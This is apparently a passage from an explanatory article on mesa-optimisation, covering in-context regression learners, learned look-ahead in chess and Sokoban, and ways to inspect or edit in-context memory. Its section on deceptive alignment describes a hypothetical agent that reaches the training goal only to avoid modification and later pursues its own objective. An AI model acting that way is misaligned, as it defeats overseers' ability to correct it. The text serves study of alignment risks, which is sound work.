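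Even on training data, the mesa-objective does not quite match the base objective. The Gaussian prior allows any matrix, but the true matrices are rotations and reflections, and a learner designed for these could filter out noise slightly better. This resembles what Hubinger and colleagues call approximate alignment, where the mesa-objective equals the base objective except for errors in how the model represents it.

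### Regression prompts and early ascent

The gap is much larger on the regression prompts $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots$ that von Oswald and colleagues gave to networks trained only on dynamical systems. To minimise next-token error, a network should predict $W^*x$ after each input $x$ and zero after each answer, since the next input is random. The inner objective instead measures how well a single matrix fits every pair of neighbouring tokens, including the spurious pairs that join each answer to the next input.

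A false pair can make the network's forecast worse after one example than it would be with none. Suppose the rule is $y=-x$, the first example pairs 1 with −1, and the next input is −2. The correct answer is 2, so a forecast of zero has a squared error of 4. The true pair alone gives a slope of −1 and the correct forecast. But if the network also pairs −1 with −2, least squares on both pairs gives a slope of (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 and a forecast of −1, with a squared error of 9.

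Other inputs would have given a better result, but in higher dimensions the average error also rises at first. A rough calculation treats the pairs as independent and half of them as false. For $p$ pairs in $d$ dimensions, with $p<d-1$, the expected squared error of unpenalised least squares, divided by that of always forecasting zero, is about

$$1-\frac{3p}{4d}+\frac{3p}{4(d-p-1)}.$$

The second term is the gain from fitting true pairs, and the third, which is always larger, is the harm from fitting false pairs as if they were exact. With ten dimensions, the ratio is about 1.15 after two examples, which supply three pairs. Once there are clearly more pairs than dimensions, the ratio becomes $\frac14+\frac{3d}{4(p-d-1)}$. It returns to 1 after about 11 examples and then falls towards a quarter, but never below it, however long the prompt is. Penalising large weights reduces the initial rise.

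Researchers call this rise "early ascent". Von Oswald and colleagues present the false pairs as one cause, but they did not test whether such pairs also cause early ascent in large language models.

The separator token that reduced the damage was a single vector, tuned for 5,000 steps on batches of 256 prompts with the network's weights fixed. Twenty more tuned vectors at the start of the prompt helped further, mainly with the first few examples. A two-layer network with a Mesa layer improved in the same way.

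Plain least squares does not explain the improvement. The separator prevents the network from pairing an answer with the next input, but the answer is now paired with the separator, so the answer still counts as an input and still shrinks the fitted rule by about half. The network probably uses the separator in another way, perhaps through softmax layers that respond differently to this one vector. Whatever the mechanism, adding one vector to the prompt changed what the network learned from its examples without changing the trained weights.

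### Pseudo-alignment or ordinary failure

Von Oswald and colleagues' networks fit the 2019 paper's description of side-effect alignment well. In this type of pseudo-alignment, pursuing the mesa-objective happens to serve the base objective in training. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. It keeps the house clean until it has the chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. In the networks, good forecasts are likewise a side effect of fitting neighbouring vectors, and the forecasts depend on all neighbours following the same rule.

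One might object that every statistical method fails when its assumptions are false, and that nobody calls a linear regression misaligned because it predicts badly on curved data.

The inner loss helps to separate the two kinds of failure. When the one-layer networks overshot on unusually large inputs, the failure was one of capability, because the step was too long to fit even the examples in the prompt, and so the networks did badly on the inner objective too. On the regression prompts, the network's errors resembled those of least squares on the same pairs, so it apparently did well on the inner objective and badly on the base objective, like the maze agent that goes to red objects instead of doors.

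This reading has two weak points. The researchers compared error curves but did not measure the network's inner loss. They also changed the scoring along with the data, counting errors only on the answers, while the training loss covers every token.

Pseudo-alignment still fairly describes the structure, but the network cannot act on its objective as the robot does when it makes more dust. It cannot rearrange its prompt to get pairs that are easier to fit. When a language model generates text, its outputs do become its later inputs, but a regression step still treats the existing pairs as fixed and adjusts only the matrix, without choosing outputs for their effect on later pairs.

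### What deceptive alignment would require

The most serious scenario in the 2019 paper is deceptive alignment, where a model performs well in training solely to avoid being modified. In the paper's example, an agent runs five times in a grid, and training can modify it only after each of the first two runs. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the agent's objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. If the agent goes to B in the first run, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the other three.

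Hubinger and colleagues give three necessary conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's objective must extend across parameter updates. The model must represent that training selects it by some base objective and represent, at least roughly, what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end.

The regression learners meet none of these conditions. Their matrix $\Phi$ lasts for only one sequence, and a new loss $L_t$ replaces the old one at every token. Parameter updates happen between sequences, and the inner loss has no term for them. The networks also receive only vectors from simulated systems, and these vectors contain no information about a training process.

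The objective of these learned optimisers also concerns the vectors in a sequence, not the state of the world. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about optimisers whose objectives and procedures extend to the real world, because these might take extreme actions that nobody intended. Minimising squared error over a set of matrices has a well-defined answer, and more computation only brings the learner closer to it.

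### Does an inner learner make such goals likelier?

The 2019 paper gives several conditions that favour mesa-optimisation in general. One is diversity of tasks, which the paper illustrates with a toy model. Let $P$ be the total optimisation effort that training can spend, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. The environment has $N$ kinds of situation, each requiring a different policy. Producing a model that can do $x$ bits of optimisation for itself costs training $f(x)$ bits. The effort applied to each situation is then

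$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

Training has to divide its remaining effort among all the situations, whereas the model can apply its own effort to the one it faces. Suppose $P$ is 100 and producing a model with $x=5$ uses 40 of it. With two situations, a model that does no optimisation gets 100/2 = 50 bits per situation, and the optimising model gets 60/2 + 5 = 35. With ten situations the figures are 10 and 11, and with a hundred they are 1 and 5.6.

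The dynamical-system experiments fit this model at its two extremes. Training produced an inner learner when every sequence had its own matrix but not when all sequences shared one. This is some of the best experimental support for the diversity argument, although it comes from a task that least squares solves almost perfectly.

Gradient descent must also be able to reach the algorithm. It improves a network gradually, so it may never find an algorithm that is useless until all its parts are in place. The unfinished forum post *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* relies on this point. It responds to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that training could give AI systems unintended goals, much as evolution gave humans desires that no longer serve reproduction. The post argues that genes can easily build loops because a gene or neuron acts many times in a lifetime,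 whereas gradient descent would have to coordinate separate weights for every round of a loop in a transformer.

The post's author stopped writing it after discovering the gradient-descent results, which seemed to refute its argument. A commenter suggested that these results arise because a self-attention layer is already close to a gradient step, so each layer can learn to perform one that lowers the loss, even if no other layer does the same. Optimisers less similar to attention could still be very hard to find. The author later decided that an odd variant of gradient descent, found in simplified transformers trained on special problems, does not refute the general claim about loops. The argument does not apply to recurrent networks, which reuse their weights, and the author finds those somewhat more worrying.

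Linear recurrent models thus have two of the features that favour inner optimisers. Their basic update is close to a learning rule, and they carry stored results from one token to the next. A built-in optimiser may make a learned one less likely, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest, but only if it performs the kind of optimisation the task needs. For example, a model with a Mesa layer might not need to learn least squares, but it would still have to learn planning if the task required it.

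These conditions affect whether a model optimises much more than what it optimises for. In the 2019 paper, a more direct route to human-like goals is modelling people. To predict human behaviour, a model may need to represent how people choose between actions, and it could then use the same computation to choose its own actions. This depends on the training data, and it could happen in a softmax transformer as easily as in a network of DeltaNet layers.

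### Optimisers and goals as separate evidence

People in the forum discussion drew two conclusions from the gradient-descent results. The first is that training can find optimisers. The post's author conceded in the comments that gradient descent can apparently build such algorithms more easily than the post had claimed. This matters for inner alignment because one possible reply to the problem had been that training would never produce an inner optimiser.

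The second is that the results show nothing about goals. Another commenter on the post argued that a transformer may learn thousands of algorithms, including one for addition, others for translation, and one for linear regression that resembles gradient descent. Finding the regression algorithm does not mean that an inner objective governs the model's behaviour as a whole. The author agreed, and added that gradient descent on a prediction error sounds much less dangerous than an internal search for actions that maximise some goal.

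The experiments support both conclusions, which are compatible, so it is a mistake to use the first as evidence against the second. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that AI safety should rely more on rules and incentives for groups of AI agents, because training cannot guarantee what an agent's objectives will be. They say that compression, diverse environments and tasks that need planning make mesa-optimisation likely in capable systems, and they cite work on learning during the forward pass as a further development of the hypothesis. That work supports the claim that a network can learn a procedure for learning, but it gives no reason to expect the procedure's objective to concern the world or to resist correction.

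Pierucci and colleagues say the most direct evidence that goals can emerge spontaneously comes from studies like one in the video game CoinRun. Researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This shows that an agent's skills can carry over to new levels when the intended goal does not, whether or not the agent runs an internal search. The regression networks, by contrast, have a fairly well understood inner procedure but no goal beyond fitting data.

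### Learned planning in chess and Sokoban

Networks that play games come closer to the search over actions that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. They noted that the best chess programs relied on a hand-written tree search, and guessed that a network that played well without one would have to learn something similar. Leela Chess Zero's network can choose a move in a single pass, without the tree search, so it can be used to test this guess.

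Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied puzzles with one clearly best line of play that is hard to find without considering future moves. They used activation patching and found that changing activations at the squares where later moves in that line would land had unusually large effects on the network's choice of current move. Most studies of in-context gradient descent lack this kind of causal evidence.

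The study did not identify the algorithm or test whether Leela compares several lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues suggest one might call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

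A network that looks ahead may still not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the earlier analyses on puzzles that Leela gets wrong, and concludes that learned priors override the look-ahead rather than that the look-ahead fails. This complicates claims about mesa-optimisation, because finding an optimiser inside a network does not establish that it controls the output. Likewise, an inner regression may be only one of several influences on a language model's next token.

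*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examines a network trained by reinforcement learning to play a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network has no built-in planner but can make use of extra thinking time. The paper looks for plans, defined as complete sequences of future actions, and tests whether they affect what the network does. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) then describes the mechanism, in which channels represent paths and kernels extend plans.

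The Sokoban results show that training can produce computations about future actions in networks that have to act, but the network is recurrent and not linear, so they do not show that DeltaNet or Mamba would learn to plan. A linear recurrent model trained as an agent would therefore be a better test of the 2019 worry about mesa-optimisation than another regression network. Researchers would need to find plans in the model, identify the criterion it uses to rank them, and check whether that criterion still matches the reward in unfamiliar levels. Finding plans alone would not show that the model explicitly represents an objective.

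### Inspecting and editing what a layer learns

If a model is going to develop an inner optimiser anyway, one whose equations are known may be safer. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that replacing a chain of layers with one layer that solves a stated problem makes a network more interpretable. In a Mesa layer, researchers can read the keys, the values and the penalty at any token, and calculate the exact matrix that the layer has fitted. In an ordinary transformer, they first have to establish that the model is performing regression at all.

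It is hard to tell from the formula what the fitted matrix is for, though. Keys and values are learned vectors without obvious meanings, and later layers determine how the result is used. The written objective can even be misleading, since LaCT models trained with its sign reversed did about as well as the originals. For these reasons, some alignment researchers doubt that such layers will give developers much control over what the whole network optimises for.

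A more ambitious proposal is to find a model's internal search process and give it a new target. In a Mesa layer, this would only require changing the values. But the new target would apply only to one head's regression, and the model might have no overall search to redirect. Sceptics also point out that the quality of a search often depends mostly on which candidates it considers, and replacing the target would not change how those candidates are generated.

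In-context learning also creates a problem for methods that remove unwanted behaviour from trained weights. Even if developers remove the influence of the training examples that produced a behaviour, a prompt with new examples could teach it again. When von Oswald and colleagues changed the regression rule partway through a prompt, their network learned the second rule too, although it had never trained on prompts where the rule changed. Developers who remove a behaviour therefore need to test the model with prompts that demonstrate it, as well as with ordinary requests.

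They could also edit the examples that the layer learns from. This is unusually simple in a Mesa layer, which stores its data as two sums. They can remove a pair by subtracting its contribution, adjusted for any forgetting, from both sums. In the earlier example with two overlapping keys, removing the second pair leaves a memory that returns 1 for the first key and about 0.6 for the second, as if the second pair had never occurred. In DeltaNet, each correction depends on the errors left by earlier ones, so removing a pair would require the layer to process the later tokens again.

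Even in a Mesa layer, the deletion is exact only for that layer's memory. Later layers have already computed keys and values from its old outputs, and these may still contain information about the deleted pair. In hybrid models such as Kimi K3, the softmax layers also store keys and values for every token, so the examples would remain available there after the delta-rule memory was cleared.
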